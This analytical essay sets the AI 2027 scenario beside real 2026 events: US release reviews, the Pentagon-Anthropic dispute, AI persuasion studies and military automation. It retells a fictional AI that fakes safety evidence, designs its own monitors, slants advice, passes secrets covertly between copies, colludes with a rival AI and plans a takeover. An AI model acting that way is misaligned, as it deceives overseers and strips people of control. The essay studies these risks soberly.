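Real officials stepped in earlier than those in the scenario. President Trump signed the executive order *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026) on 2 June 2026, about eight months before AI becomes the fictional administration's second-highest priority. Under the order, companies can give the government access to their most capable models for up to 30 days before releasing them to other trusted partners. The director of the National Security Agency, which handles electronic spying and codebreaking, decides which models are covered, based on a classified test of their hacking ability. The scheme is voluntary, and the order states that it doesn't authorise compulsory licensing.

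A version of the race argument helped shorten the review. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, reports that Trump dropped a planned 90-day review after industry leaders argued that it would slow American AI development relative to China. The final order set a 30-day review instead.

On 12 June the Commerce Department went much further, using export controls to bar all foreign nationals from Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5, then Anthropic's newest models. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, the United States had previously applied such controls to the chips that train AI, but never to a model. The department cited a possible jailbreak, a way around the safeguards that stop a model from helping hackers. The Council on Foreign Relations notes that people disagree about the real trigger. Some blame Anthropic for sharing a powerful version with a South Korean telecoms company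 without the White House's permission.

Anthropic suspended both models for everyone because it couldn't check its users' nationality in real time, as it explained in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June. In return, 9to5Mac reports, Anthropic agreed to look for and fix security risks, report malicious activity and work with the government on how to handle future releases.

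On 26 June, OpenAI limited its new model, GPT-5.6, to a small group of partners at the government's request, and in July the administration approved a wider launch. The request was not an order, but in *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (Center for American Progress), Adam Conner argues that it was voluntary in name only because OpenAI had seen what happened to Anthropic. Conner's think tank is a liberal critic of the administration, but *What Should Be Done* (2026), from the right-leaning Foundation for American Innovation, had already reached much the same conclusion in June.

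The government has shown that it can delay a release, but "licensing" may suggest a more orderly system than the one that exists. A normal licensing system has published standards that every company must meet. In June, Lawfare, a website about national security law, noted reports that the government had no plans to apply similar export controls to other models with comparable hacking ability. The administration finished its framework in August but didn't publish it. In October, Conner (2026, *The Many Open Questions*) wrote that outsiders still didn't know which models the framework covered or who was allowed to see it.

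### How well the scenario predicted this

*AI 2027* was right that the executive branch would act largely without Congress, that officials would worry more about hacking than misalignment, and that they would keep much of their policy secret. It may also have been right about allies. In the story, Britain knows nothing about OpenBrain's best models. Conner lists as an open question whether the real framework prevents companies from sharing models with foreign governments.

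AI 2027 also predicted a defence contract, but not the dispute that came with it. In February 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk". The Center for American Progress describes this as a response to Anthropic's attempt to negotiate the terms on which the Pentagon could use its AI on classified systems. OpenAI signed a contract for classified work a day after the government moved against Anthropic. Just Security reports speculation that the same dispute explains why the government singled out Anthropic's models in June. In the scenario, by contrast, OpenBrain has the President's support throughout, and he has already taken its side when its American rivals ask for rules to slow it down in July 2027.

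The fictional government is also much more relaxed about releases than the real one. That same month, outside testers find that Agent-3-mini, the cheap version of Agent-3, could help amateurs make biological weapons if someone retrains it on the right data. OpenBrain releases it anyway, because the model resists jailbreaks and the company keeps the weights on its own servers. Real officials forced Fable 5 offline three days after its launch because of a possible jailbreak.

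AI 2027 also differs from reality because OpenBrain has a clear lead over its American rivals, so one committee can slow down the best American AI by slowing down one company. By early 2026, several real companies were competing for the lead. In response, the AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* describes a new scenario in which two American rivals are only a month behind OpenBrain. If a committee restrained only OpenBrain, another American company would overtake it before DeepCent did. Officials would have to slow down several companies at once, though they have far more power over American companies than over Chinese ones.

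Most of the real measures in 2026 concerned external deployment, while the committee in the story votes on internal deployment. The 30-day review happens before a release, so a company that kept a model to itself would never face it. The export controls did affect internal use at Anthropic, because they applied to its foreign employees, including some who had helped build the models. But they depended on who was using the AI, not how it behaved. Neither measure would have stopped OpenBrain's American engineers from using Agent-4 to build Agent-5.

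## How does the AI become a trusted adviser to officials?

In November 2027 Agent-5 works only inside OpenBrain. By the end of December it is talking to cabinet officials, military leaders and the most powerful members of Congress. Within a few months most of the senior people in the government trust its advice, mainly because it is good at the work they give it.

### November: Agent-5 wins over the committee

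OpenBrain's managers are already used to taking advice from an AI. Over the summer, Agent-3 suggested how to divide the company's resources and handle its relationship with the government. The managers were sceptical at first, but came to trust Agent-3 as its short-term advice turned out well. They found it less helpful on decisions whose effects were hard to judge, because it tended to tell people what they wanted to hear.

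In AI 2027, Agent-5 can draw on the company's email and Slack messages, and it plays office politics better than any group of humans. It knows what evidence would make the Oversight Committee stop the project, and makes sure that none appears. It also knows what evidence would earn the committee's trust, and quickly produces it.

The AI Futures Project gives the example of a fake tool for reading an AI's thoughts. The tool is accurate in every test case but wrongly reports that the model's own thoughts are harmless. Anyone who suspects a trick has to argue against a perfect test record and ends up sounding like a conspiracy theorist.

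The committee is also easy to persuade, because Agent-5 only has to confirm what most members already believe. The committee voted in October to keep using Agent-4, nothing has visibly gone wrong since, and China is only three months behind.

Agent-5 then shows the committee that with more freedom it could run power plants and datacentres more efficiently, develop very profitable products and lobby the government for OpenBrain. It could also help the military with research and cyberattacks on China. The committee is delighted and gives it more autonomy in all these areas.

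The committee keeps the monitoring system, but Agent-5 designed much of it. Agent-2 does most of the monitoring because Agent-3 and Agent-4 cost more to run than Agent-5, and OpenBrain finds it hard to justify paying more for a less capable AI.

Internal deployment is enough for Agent-5 to gain officials' trust. The government representatives on the committee see its work because they help run the project. Even its lobbying counts as internal deployment, because OpenBrain is the user.

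### December: officials come to depend on it

In December, OpenBrain gives a few officials direct access to Agent-5, which they talk to by video through a charismatic avatar. It works like the best employee they have ever had, at 100 times the speed, and they find it better company than any human. Almost everyone with access spends hours a day with it.

A few officials refuse to use Agent-5. Their colleagues call them Luddites if they object on principle, and dinosaurs if they simply don't want to change. Both groups lose out to rivals who use it, which pressures other officials to do the same. A senator might think Congress would be safer if nobody used Agent-5, and still use it because her opponents do.

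Officials soon find Agent-5 hard to give up. The AI Futures Project compares losing access to it with having to work without a laptop while also losing your best friend. By mid-2028, Agent-5 still needs permission for major decisions, but the people in charge almost always accept its recommendations.

Agent-5 uses this trust to slant its advice. Suppose a cabinet secretary asks whether the government should pay outsiders to inspect OpenBrain's monitoring system. Agent-5 could explain at length what the inspection would cost, how long it would take and how close behind DeepCent is, and mention only briefly that the system relies on an obsolete model to monitor a far more capable one. Every sentence would be true, and a critic who noticed the imbalance would struggle to prove it was deliberate. In the story, a few people do notice that Agent-5 plays down arguments against its own interests.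 Nobody listens, partly because earlier warnings about AI-made bioweapons, disinformation and stock market crashes didn't come true.

Agent-5 also brokers favours between politicians. It might tell an official that a senator wants a particular project and might support the administration's plans in return. Human lobbyists arrange similar deals, but they have to find out what each politician wants, whereas Agent-5 already knows because it advises both sides.

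The copies of Agent-5 that handle classified information run on separate, more secure computers, and OpenBrain has trained them to keep secrets. But Agent-5 has built in hidden ways for them to pass anything important to the other copies. Officials are in effect all confiding in the same adviser, though they believe their advisers are separate and discreet. Within a few months, Agent-5 knows everything important that happens in OpenBrain and the American government.

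Agent-5 mostly follows the rules. It might blackmail an especially stubborn official, but only if it were extremely sure of getting away with it. It could plausibly stage a coup already, but humans might still switch it off, so it prefers to gain power slowly.

### Would a typical lobbyist be persuasive enough?

In Appendix O of the PDF edition, the AI Futures Project says a superintelligence might be able to persuade a person to betray their country just by typing to them. The project isn't sure, so it leaves this out of the story and doesn't assume that Agent-5 can talk anyone into anything.

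Agent-5 does ordinary corporate politics and lobbying, but it gives better advice than other lobbyists and reacts to events faster. Many important people already believe that it is safe, and it can quickly produce arguments for that belief. These people also have other things to worry about, including voters, jobs and China. The AI Futures Project concludes that the story would still make sense if Agent-5 were only as charismatic, and as good at politics, lobbying and strategy, as a typical corporate lobbyist.

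That is true of some steps but not all of them.

| What Agent-5 does | Could a typical lobbyist do it? | What else does it take? |
|---|---|---|
| Reassures a committee that already wants to continue | Yes | Fake safety evidence that fools experts |
| Slants its advice | Yes | Officials who can't get equally good advice elsewhere |
| Arranges favours between politicians | Yes, on a small scale | Access to most of the people who matter |
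| Becomes indispensable to officials | Rarely | Better and faster work than a human aide can do |
| Learns almost everything that happens in government | No | Copies in many offices that secretly share information |

Agent-5 doesn't need unusual charm for any of these steps, because most of the people it deals with want to believe it and it can influence them with methods that lobbyists use every day. It does need to be far better than humans at AI research, or its fake evidence would fail the safety team's tests. It also needs copies in many offices that can share secrets without anyone noticing.

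Agent-5's skill at strategy is the hardest part of the claim to accept. Officials rely on Agent-5 largely because it finds better ways to achieve their goals than they can. If it were only as good at strategy as a typical lobbyist, it would still be fast and never tire, but officials would have less reason to prefer its judgement to their own staff's. They also think Agent-5 works for them, so they don't allow for bias as they would with a lobbyist, who they know works for someone else.

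Scott Alexander, one of the scenario's authors, thinks AI could probably become more persuasive than any human, though he holds this view weakly and doesn't think the story depends on it. In *My Takeaways From AI 2027*, he argues that charisma is an ordinary skill that some people learn better than others. If the best human persuaders were close to the limit, many talented people would be bunched just below it. Instead, a few people such as Bill Clinton are far more persuasive than everyone else, which suggests that even they could be surpassed. This is a reasonable argument that humans haven't reached the limit, but it doesn't show how far above them the limit is, and persuasion also depends on how much the listener is willing to change.

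### What experiments have found

Researchers have tested AI persuasion mostly on members of the public. The largest study, *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI* (Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues, *Science*, 2025), involved 76,977 British adults. Each talked to one of 19 AI models, which tried to persuade them of a position on one of 707 political issues. They rated their agreement from 0 to 100 before and after the conversation, which lasted nine minutes on average.

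The AI moved opinions by an average of 9.4 points compared with a control group. The most persuasive combination of model, training and instructions would move them by an estimated 15.9 points, or 26.5 among people who initially disagreed. About 40% of the effect of one model, GPT-4o, remained a month later.

The models persuaded people mainly by giving them a lot of information. Telling a model to use facts and evidence made it 27% more persuasive than simply telling it to be persuasive did. The same instruction also made some models less accurate. In one version of GPT-4o, the share of accurate claims fell from 78% to 62%.

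Some of the results suggest that AI will not soon be irresistibly persuasive. Tailoring arguments to the individual added less than half a point on average. The researchers predicted that training a model with 100 times as much computing power would add only about three points, though they found that better training methods could add more.

A later study, *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), compared AI with skilled human persuaders in 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people. The human persuaders included 56 elite debaters, four of them world champions. The debaters helped choose the issues, did about eight hours of paid research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. AI still moved opinions 4.6 points further than the debaters did. It beat professional canvassers from a British fundraising firm by 5.9 points.

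The AI's advantage came from how much it could write. It replied almost instantly with an average of 294 words, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. When the researchers limited the AI to human speed and length, it did no better than debaters who had practised against it. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and the participants mostly couldn't tell them apart.

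When the researchers contacted participants again five to ten months later, the AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect was no longer detectable.

Changing someone's opinion doesn't necessarily change what they do. *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026) tested this on 14,779 British adults, using real petitions. In the second of two experiments, a short conversation with an AI made people 19.7 percentage points more likely to sign. But the models and methods that changed opinions most weren't the ones that produced the most signatures. The AI changed opinions mainly among people who didn't already support the cause, and got signatures mainly from people who did.

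The evidence on donations is mixed. In the study with professional canvassers, participants could give part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to an AI raised the average gift by 21 pence, compared with seven pence for the canvassers. But in *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations* (Maier, Wong and colleagues, 2026), participants rated the AI as more trustworthy and convincing than the human advisers, yet the study found no difference in donations between people who discussed the decision with an AI, with another person or with nobody.

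### Would this work on experienced officials?

None of these experiments tested a cabinet secretary who takes advice from the same AI every day for months. Officials know far more about their work than most survey participants, and they have staff who can check what an AI tells them. Knowledge seems to reduce AI's advantage a little. In the comparison with human persuaders, AI's lead was 5.4 points among people who knew more about the issue and 7.0 among those who knew less, though even the better-informed participants were members of the public.

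The decisions were also less important. People risk very little by signing a petition or giving away some of a £1 bonus, while an official who gives an AI control of a weapons programme could lose their career if it goes wrong.

Other differences make Agent-5's task easier. The participants talked to a stranger for a few minutes, and most of the effect faded within months. Agent-5 talks to officials for hours every day, so it can repeat and reinforce its arguments. Hackenburg and colleagues say researchers still need to test whether repeated conversations make the effects last or grow. They also suggest that AI might do less well against people the listener already knows and trusts, but in AI 2027, Agent-5 becomes one of the officials' closest advisers.

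Outside a paid survey, most people won't sit through a long political argument with a chatbot. Hackenburg and colleagues consider this perhaps the most important limit on AI persuasion in real life. Agent-5 avoids this limit because officials come to it for help with their own work.

Agent-5 also rarely has to change anyone's mind. The Oversight Committee already wants to continue, and the military already worries about China. The petition experiments suggest that AI can be good at getting people to act on views they already hold.

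In most of the experiments, an AI argued openly for one side, whereas Agent-5 mostly influences officials through what it leaves out of its advice. There is less evidence on this kind of influence. *Issue Bias in Generative AI Writing Assistance* (2026) cites two studies in which biased AI suggestions shifted people's political views, sometimes without their noticing.

Advice from the same AI can also make people's decisions more alike. In *AI Sycophancy and Decisions* (2026), 1,500 participants discussed various decisions with an AI that framed its advice to suit each person's existing inclinations. Their choices still ended up 0.22 standard deviations closer together on average. An AI that advised most of a government might have a similar effect, even if each official felt that it understood and agreed with them.

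The experiments make it plausible that an AI could influence officials without superhuman charm, but they don't show that it could do so reliably for months, on important decisions, without anyone finding out.

### How officials used AI in 2025 and 2026

Most documented use of AI by civilian officials has been for help with writing. In November 2026, according to EconoTimes' *Downing Street Says Aide Sought ChatGPT Feedback on Speech Draft* (2026), an aide to British prime minister Andy Burnham asked ChatGPT to comment on a draft speech. The government said it hadn't used the suggestions.

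Officials probably use AI much more than the public knows. According to *Detecting undisclosed LLM-generated content in parliamentary texts* (2026), politicians rarely disclose using AI. British government guidance recommends labelling AI-written text, but such guidance usually isn't binding.

Governments disagree about how much to let officials use AI. Irish civil servants can use some AI tools, but Hosford (2026), in *Government departments deny using AI to answer questions from TDs*, reports that they can't use them to write answers to members of parliament or journalists. Britain's AI minister, by contrast, ordered changes to guidance that had urged civil servants to limit their use of AI, as Koopman (2026) reports in *AI minister updates guidance after 'don’t thank ChatGPT' advice to civil servants*.

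The closest known case to an AI advising an official on a major decision involves President Trump. In a letter to him, House Judiciary Democrats (2026) cite press reports that during a meeting with Elon Musk in the Oval Office in December 2025, he spent hours talking to Musk's chatbot, Grok. He reportedly asked how Venezuelans would react if the United States captured their president, Nicolás Maduro. Grok told him that Maduro was deeply unpopular and that many Venezuelans would probably celebrate. A few weeks later, Trump ordered the military to capture Maduro.

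Trump's question bore directly on a decision, which goes well beyond help with a speech. But according to The Korea Times' *Does White House ask AI to decide policy?* (2026), there is no evidence that Grok's answer determined the operation. Trump may already have made up his mind, or have heard the same thing from his staff.

The aftermath was more like AI 2027. Venezuelan exiles in the United States celebrated Maduro's capture, and Trump reportedly came away thinking Grok was ingenious. In the scenario, OpenBrain's managers come to trust Agent-3 in much the same way, after its short-term advice turns out well. One correct prediction is weak evidence that an AI will give good advice about something else, especially when a human expert could easily have made the same prediction.

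These cases show that senior officials are willing to consult AI, and at least one head of government has reportedly asked it about a military operation. The cases don't show officials relying on one AI for most of their decisions, as officials in the scenario do by early 2028.

### Would rival advisers and distrust limit its influence?

Real officials get advice from many sources, including staff, agencies, lobbyists and political allies. Anyone who lost an argument because of Agent-5 would have a reason to look for flaws in its advice. Officials could also ask another company's AI the same question and compare the answers.

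Officials would have good reason to be suspicious of Agent-5. After the leak about Agent-4 in October 2027, many legislators say that stopping AI is their top priority. Two months later, some of the most powerful members of Congress are spending hours a day with Agent-5, the same company's next model. Even if it is extremely useful, this is a very fast change in attitude.

The strongest reason for officials to rely on Agent-5 is that the alternatives are much worse. OpenBrain's American rivals are three to nine months behind, and Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* puts the best open-source models a year or two behind the leaders. In December 2027, a company six months behind would offer something like the Agent-3 that OpenBrain had in June. An official who relied on it would be at a disadvantage against colleagues who used Agent-5.

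A weaker AI could still provide a useful check. In the story, OpenBrain's older models flag some of Agent-4's lies as suspicious, but the company ignores the alignment team's urgent memos about this. So a second opinion from a rival model would help only if someone with enough power took it seriously.

Rival models may also share some faults. *Can Commercial LLMs Be Parliamentary Political Companions?* (2026) cites research in which most commercial models leaned left on political orientation tests. If several models share a bias, comparing their answers won't reveal it.

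This reply depends heavily on OpenBrain's clear lead, which no real company had in early 2026. If two companies had equally capable models, officials could use each to look for omissions in the other's advice, and neither group would fall behind. But a short lag could still matter if progress became as fast as in the story. By September 2027 OpenBrain is making about a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week, so a rival one month behind would be missing about four years' worth.

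Distrust of AI has also led to real attempts at oversight. After the reports about Grok, House Democrats told Trump that the White House must by law keep official conversations with chatbots as presidential records, and asked for a briefing on how it protects classified information. In *House Democrats Demand Trump Preserve Grok AI Chats After TIME Report*, Cortellessa (2026) described the demand, days before the midterm elections, as a preview of the scrutiny Trump would face if Democrats won the House.

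But they sent their letter in late October 2026, about ten months after the reported conversation and long after the military operation. In AI 2027, officials come to depend on Agent-5 within a few months. Investigators could use records of its conversations to help find obvious lies, but would find it much harder to prove manipulation if everything Agent-5 had told an official was true.

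## Why does the military hand weapons and command to the AI?

By the end of 2027, American military leaders can talk to Agent-5, but it doesn't run any weapons or give any orders. In 2028 it tells them that China is using AI to build new weapons, and offers to do the same for the United States.

### How Agent-5 gets into the armed forces

In August 2027, before Agent-5 exists, the President asks whether it is safe to connect OpenBrain's AI to command-and-control networks, the systems that commanders use to track their forces and send orders. The military hasn't yet connected the newest models. It has tried older ones for data analysis and surveillance, and plans to do much more.

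By the time Agent-5 warns defence officials about China, they have worried for months about what a rival's AI could do. They wonder whether a rival's AI could undermine nuclear deterrence, which depends on each side being able to strike back after an attack, and whether a six-month lead in AI would let one country's hackers leave the other blind and defenceless.

In 2028 Agent-5 tells commanders that China is using DeepCent's models to build drones, robots, hypersonic missiles and interceptors that shoot down missiles. It also says AI could help China launch a nuclear first strike, an attack meant to destroy America's nuclear weapons before they can be used. Agent-5 promises weapons to match China's within a few months.

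The commanders are uneasy about letting a system act without a person approving each decision, but they allow it anyway and speed up Agent-5's deployment in the armed forces and the arms industry. Chinese AIs make the same argument in Beijing.

AI 2027 doesn't specify which decisions no longer need human approval, and the AI's power depends on which ones. Some warships can already shoot down incoming missiles automatically, because a person would react too slowly. Letting an AI choose whom to attack, and when, gives it far more power.

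### How each side's fear confirms the other's

Agent-5 can give a false warning that later comes true. Suppose America and China have 1,000 autonomous drones each, and Agent-5 tells American commanders that China has 2,000. The commanders want 10% more than China, so they build up to 2,200. China sees the new factories by satellite, and they seem to confirm what its own AI has been saying about America. China also wants 10% more than its rival, so it builds up to 2,420. American spies now find more Chinese drones than Agent-5 reported, so its false warning looks like an underestimate.

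Political scientists call this a security dilemma, in which one country's efforts to feel safer make its rival feel less safe. Such dilemmas can arise without AI, but in the scenario the same AI raises the alarm, interprets the evidence and offers the weapons, and it gains power if the commanders accept them. The two countries' AIs have also secretly agreed to support each other against humans, so each has little reason to calm its own side.

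A sceptical general could send human analysts to check, and they would find real Chinese factories making weapons. To show that Agent-5 had misled everyone, the analysts would have to prove that China was building the weapons mainly because America was building its own, and satellite photographs can't show why China was building them.

By 2029, many new weapons are designed to counter other new weapons. Insect-sized drones can poison soldiers before anyone notices them, and bird-sized drones hunt the insect-sized ones. Both countries have better interceptors for long-range nuclear missiles, as well as missiles that are harder to intercept.

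A real incident in spring 2026 came close to the first step of this process. During the war with Iran, an intelligence report claimed that a Chinese ship in the Middle East was carrying parts for a nuclear weapons programme. Lillis and Cohen (2026) revealed the episode for CNN in *US military had close call after using AI for false intelligence report*. An analyst had used AI and misidentified the cargo, according to *Human oversight won't solve AI warfare's risks* (Keating, 2026). The military was preparing to board the ship, and its planes were already in the air, when someone discovered the error.

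This was a mistake rather than a deception, and how the analyst used the AI isn't public. But one false report was enough to start a military operation against a nuclear power. The error would have been harder to find if the people checking the report had relied on the same AI, as they do in AI 2027.

### What each military role lets the AI do

The AI Futures Project lists ideas for what Agent-5 could offer the military. They involve four roles, each giving the AI a different kind of power.

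| Role | Example in the scenario | What the AI gains | What people can still do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weapons design | Undersea drones that find and follow enemy nuclear submarines | A say in which weapons exist and how they work | Test the weapons, or refuse to build them |
| Intelligence analysis | Going through data that occupies almost a million people today | Influence over what commanders believe | Compare its reports with other sources |
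| Command advice | Outperforming every other American strategist in war games | Influence over what commanders decide | Reject the advice |
| Direct control of drones | Small attack drones that don't need a radio signal | The ability to use force | Very little once the drones are flying |

Weapons design can increase the danger even if people keep full control of the weapons. Nuclear submarines are hard to find, so a country can rely on them to retaliate after a surprise attack. A few thousand undersea drones could take that ability away by tracking the submarines and attacking them all at once. If China learned of such a fleet, it would have good reason to fear an American first strike.

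An intelligence analyst has no authority to fire weapons, but can make an attack look necessary. In the scenario, Agent-5 also gathers intelligence by hacking, recruiting informants and interrogating people, so it would both collect the evidence and interpret it.

The AI Futures Project imagines that Agent-5 turns out to be America's best strategist in every simulation. A general could still overrule its advice, but would find that decision hard to justify after losing a battle.

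The AI needs direct control to use force without persuading anybody. The scenario's attack drones are so small that a few spies could smuggle in many of them and launch them at bases or datacentres from a few kilometres away. Because the drones have no signal, an enemy can't jam them and their owners may be unable to call them back.

The roles are more dangerous in combination. A general who doubts Agent-5's advice would normally check it against intelligence reports, but Agent-5 wrote those too. If the general asks whether a new weapon is safe, the people who understand it best probably learned about it from Agent-5.

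### Why it matters that soldiers can refuse

Armies depend on obedience but leave some room for judgement. *Single points of failure in military AI command* (Torges, 2026) describes how an order such as "take this island" becomes thousands of smaller orders as it passes down the chain of command. At each level, somebody can question an order, carry it out slowly or refuse it because it is plainly illegal. This makes it hard for one corrupt or mistaken commander to use the whole force for a catastrophic purpose.

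Torges argues that automation removes this protection. The US Air Force is developing drones that fly alongside a crewed aircraft and take orders from it. They replace human wingmen, who could hesitate or refuse. In the next stage, a lead drone receives a general order, such as to suppress the air defences in an area, and directs the other drones itself. If the armed forces keep adding levels of automated command, they could end up with one person at the top and no one below who can object. A hacker, a coup plotter or a misaligned AI would then need to compromise only a few points to control most of the force.

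The danger begins long before every soldier is gone, because it depends, in Torges's account, on how few people or machines control a decisive share of the force.

Militaries may still hand weapons and command to AI, because a country whose rival automates may feel it has to follow. A guest interviewed by Luisa Rodriguez compares future combat to a football match with 100 players on each side and 50 balls, which robots could coordinate but people couldn't. If fighting speeds up enough, requiring a person to approve each move would put a military at a disadvantage.

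An article in the US Army War College's War Room (2024) argues that authoritarian governments want AI forces partly because human soldiers might overthrow them. This makes it more plausible that Beijing would accept its AI's offer in the scenario. Replacing soldiers with AI also removes people who might refuse a disastrous order.

Torges suggests borrowing three kinds of safeguard from nuclear weapons:

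- Authentication, so that forces act only on genuine orders.
- Limits on how much of the force any one person or system can reach.
- A requirement that more than one party agree to an attack, or that those carrying it out can refuse illegal orders.

Authentication wouldn't help much against Agent-5 once commanders had authorised it to give orders. Dividing the force among several copies of Agent-5 wouldn't help either, because the copies work together. The military would have to divide it among AIs with different origins and no shared loyalty. Requiring a second person to approve attacks would be more useful, as long as that person had a source of information other than Agent-5. But Torges expects leaders to resist this kind of rule, because it limits their own power as well as the AI's.

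### Steckler's case that a military takeover is unlikely

Steckler, a former company commander in the US military, argues in *A Skeptical Take on AI Takeover Scenarios* (2026) that seizing power by force is much harder than many AI safety researchers think. An AI would have to want power, be able to defeat or deter the armed forces, and find people careless enough to let it. It could take over the military's weapons, build its own, or use threats and persuasion to make the armed forces stand down. Steckler assumes for the sake of argument that the AI wants power, but doubts that the other two conditions would be met.

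Steckler starts with how much the AI would have to control. The United States has over two million troops and about 750 bases abroad, along with thousands of aircraft and tanks and millions of small arms. People operate most of this equipment and keep it locked up and offline. Steckler was responsible for about $400 million worth of helicopters, drones, vehicles and weapons. He thinks AI agents could have disabled almost none of it, even with total control of the internet and the power grid.

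Today's drones wouldn't give an AI much of an army either. Human pilots still fly most of them, and the AI on board is usually built for one task, unlike the general models behind chatbots. Someone also has to switch on a small drone before it flies, or load a larger one onto a catapult.

Steckler then argues that the military is too slow to hand over control suddenly. Some American cavalry units still rode horses in the 1940s, about 30 years after machine guns and motor vehicles had made horses obsolete. The Defense Department used eight-inch floppy disks, a technology from the 1970s, in its nuclear command systems until 2019. He doesn't believe competition with China would remove the bureaucratic, financial and cultural obstacles that cause such delays.

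He accepts that a superintelligence might overcome any one obstacle, but thinks it is unlikely to overcome all of them. Because physical changes take time, people would also have longer to notice the danger and respond.

Steckler thinks poorly controlled military AI systems already pose serious risks well short of a takeover, and that many of the precautions against those risks would also help prevent a takeover. He expects officials to listen more readily to warnings about present dangers than to warnings about a takeover.

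### How well these objections hold up

In *Could a company overpower nations?*, on the blog Planned Obsolescence, Ajeya Cotra gives a reason why people might take the risk anyway. She argues that countries will need AI to protect themselves from other AIs, just as police need cars to catch criminals who have cars. Eventually every military would depend wholly on AI to defend against everyone else's AI. If one company's AI were far ahead, governments couldn't turn to another supplier. Their generals might understand the danger and still think going without AI was worse.

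Steckler cites a post on the forum LessWrong, *Misaligned AIs could use killer robots to take over*, as a summary of such accounts. In the version he describes as most common, the AI takes over drones and other systems that the military built and then handed to AI. His point that most of today's weapons aren't connected to the internet therefore doesn't fully answer that version. The disagreement is about how much of its arsenal the military would replace, and how soon.

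His historical examples show old equipment staying in use for a long time, which isn't quite the same as new equipment arriving slowly. The army that still had horses in the 1940s also had tanks. Commanders in AI 2027 don't need to scrap their old helicopters, because most of Agent-5's power comes from new weapons and the factories that make them.

The old weapons would still threaten the AI, and the AI Futures Project partly agrees with Steckler on this. In the scenario, Agent-5 holds back from a coup at the end of 2027 partly because humans still have nuclear weapons and a lead in physical power. It waits more than two years, and Consensus-1 then uses biological weapons instead of fighting the armed forces directly. Crewed helicopters and tanks are no use once most of the crews are dead, so Steckler's inventory is better evidence against an early robot coup than against AI 2027's ending.

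His argument about many obstacles depends on how closely the obstacles are connected. If a takeover needs five independent events, each with a 50% chance, the chance of all five is only about 3%. But an official who trusts Agent-5's intelligence reports is more likely to trust its advice, and then its weapons. If the first event has a 50% chance, and each of the other four has a 90% chance once the previous one has happened, the chance of all five is about 33%. Nobody knows the real numbers, but multiplying the probabilities as if the events were unrelated would make a takeover look much less likely than it is.

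Steckler is more convincing about speed. Cotra expects full dependence "eventually", whereas commanders in AI 2027 go from talking to Agent-5 to speeding its deployment throughout the armed forces within months. A delay of several years would give investigators more chances to catch the AI misleading people. The extra time would help less if the AI behaved well throughout, because trust in it would probably grow.

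### What armed forces were using by late 2026

Google, Meta and OpenAI have all dropped their bans on military use of their models, according to the Belfer Center, a research centre at Harvard. It also notes that smaller countries can now license military AI that they couldn't afford to build.

In July 2025 the Pentagon signed contracts worth up to $200 million each with Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI. Biddle (2026), in *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal*, describes more than 400 pages of records that The Intercept obtained by suing the government. The companies agreed to build prototypes for uses including warfighting, automated decision-making, logistics and intelligence. Those prototypes became the basis for AI tools that the military now uses on its classified networks.

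The military also offers chatbots for general use. In August 2026, the Pentagon added Grok and ChatGPT to a department-wide service that already had Google's Gemini (Vincent, 2026, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon's enterprise genAI portal*). American forces therefore have several suppliers of frontier AI, while the government in AI 2027 depends on OpenBrain.

Military leaders want to go further. General Dan Caine, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, called autonomous weapons a "key and essential part of everything we do", according to Security Boulevard's *Pentagon Grapples With Securing AI as It Moves Toward Autonomous Warfare* (2026). The Cipher Brief describes a $55 billion Pentagon bet on AI and autonomous weapons. In autumn 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command to oversee drones and AI, Keating reports. Britain has similar ambitions,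 and its new government has reinforced them, according to Cole and Wilkinson's *The United Kingdom's Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (2026).

### Who decides what the AI may do

The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic was about two uses that the company's contracts still prohibited after it had loosened its terms for national security work: "lethal autonomous warfare" and "mass surveillance of Americans". In January 2026 Hegseth told his department to put "any lawful use" into its AI contracts. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) takes the rest of the timeline from the court's opinion. On 24 February Hegseth gave the company three days to accept this term, and it refused on 26 February. On 3 March he formally declared its models a supply chain risk, and on 6 March the Pentagon ordered staff to remove them within 180 days.

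In September, an appeals court voted two to one to uphold the Pentagon's decision to label Anthropic a supply chain risk. Huamani (2026) reports in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk* that the majority thought the Pentagon reasonably feared that Anthropic might alter Claude to stop it doing work the military considered necessary. Over the summer, in a case about a different rule, a federal judge in California had ruled that the Pentagon illegally punished Anthropic for its criticism. In October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear its case, according to Constantin (2026) in *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*.

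The dispute is some evidence against the idea that the military soon becomes unable to drop an AI. Hegseth acted within a week of Anthropic's refusal, even though all the military services were using the company's models, according to one speaker quoted by The Cipher Brief. But the Pentagon allowed itself up to six months to replace them, and an AI that ran weapons and had no equally capable rival would be harder to remove.

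The court also accepted that a model's hidden design could endanger national security, but the judges were considering what Anthropic might do deliberately. In AI 2027, the AI itself has a hidden loyalty that OpenBrain's leaders don't know about, so a contract allowing every lawful use wouldn't reveal it.

Other companies have accepted broader terms. A Fudan University analysis cites a Reuters report that Google signed a classified agreement in April 2026 allowing its AI to be used for "any lawful government purpose". The agreement states that the AI shouldn't be used for domestic mass surveillance or autonomous weapons without appropriate human supervision, but it gives Google no veto over lawful operations. In *The Pentagon Asked OpenAI for Artificial Intelligence Designed to Rarely Say No*, Biddle (2026) reports that the military wanted a tool with "minimal refusal rates".

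That request may have an ordinary explanation, since an army has little use for a model that refuses to discuss weapons. But Torges's safeguards include forces that can refuse illegal orders. If the military trains its AI to refuse as rarely as possible, it needs to avoid removing refusals of illegal orders too.

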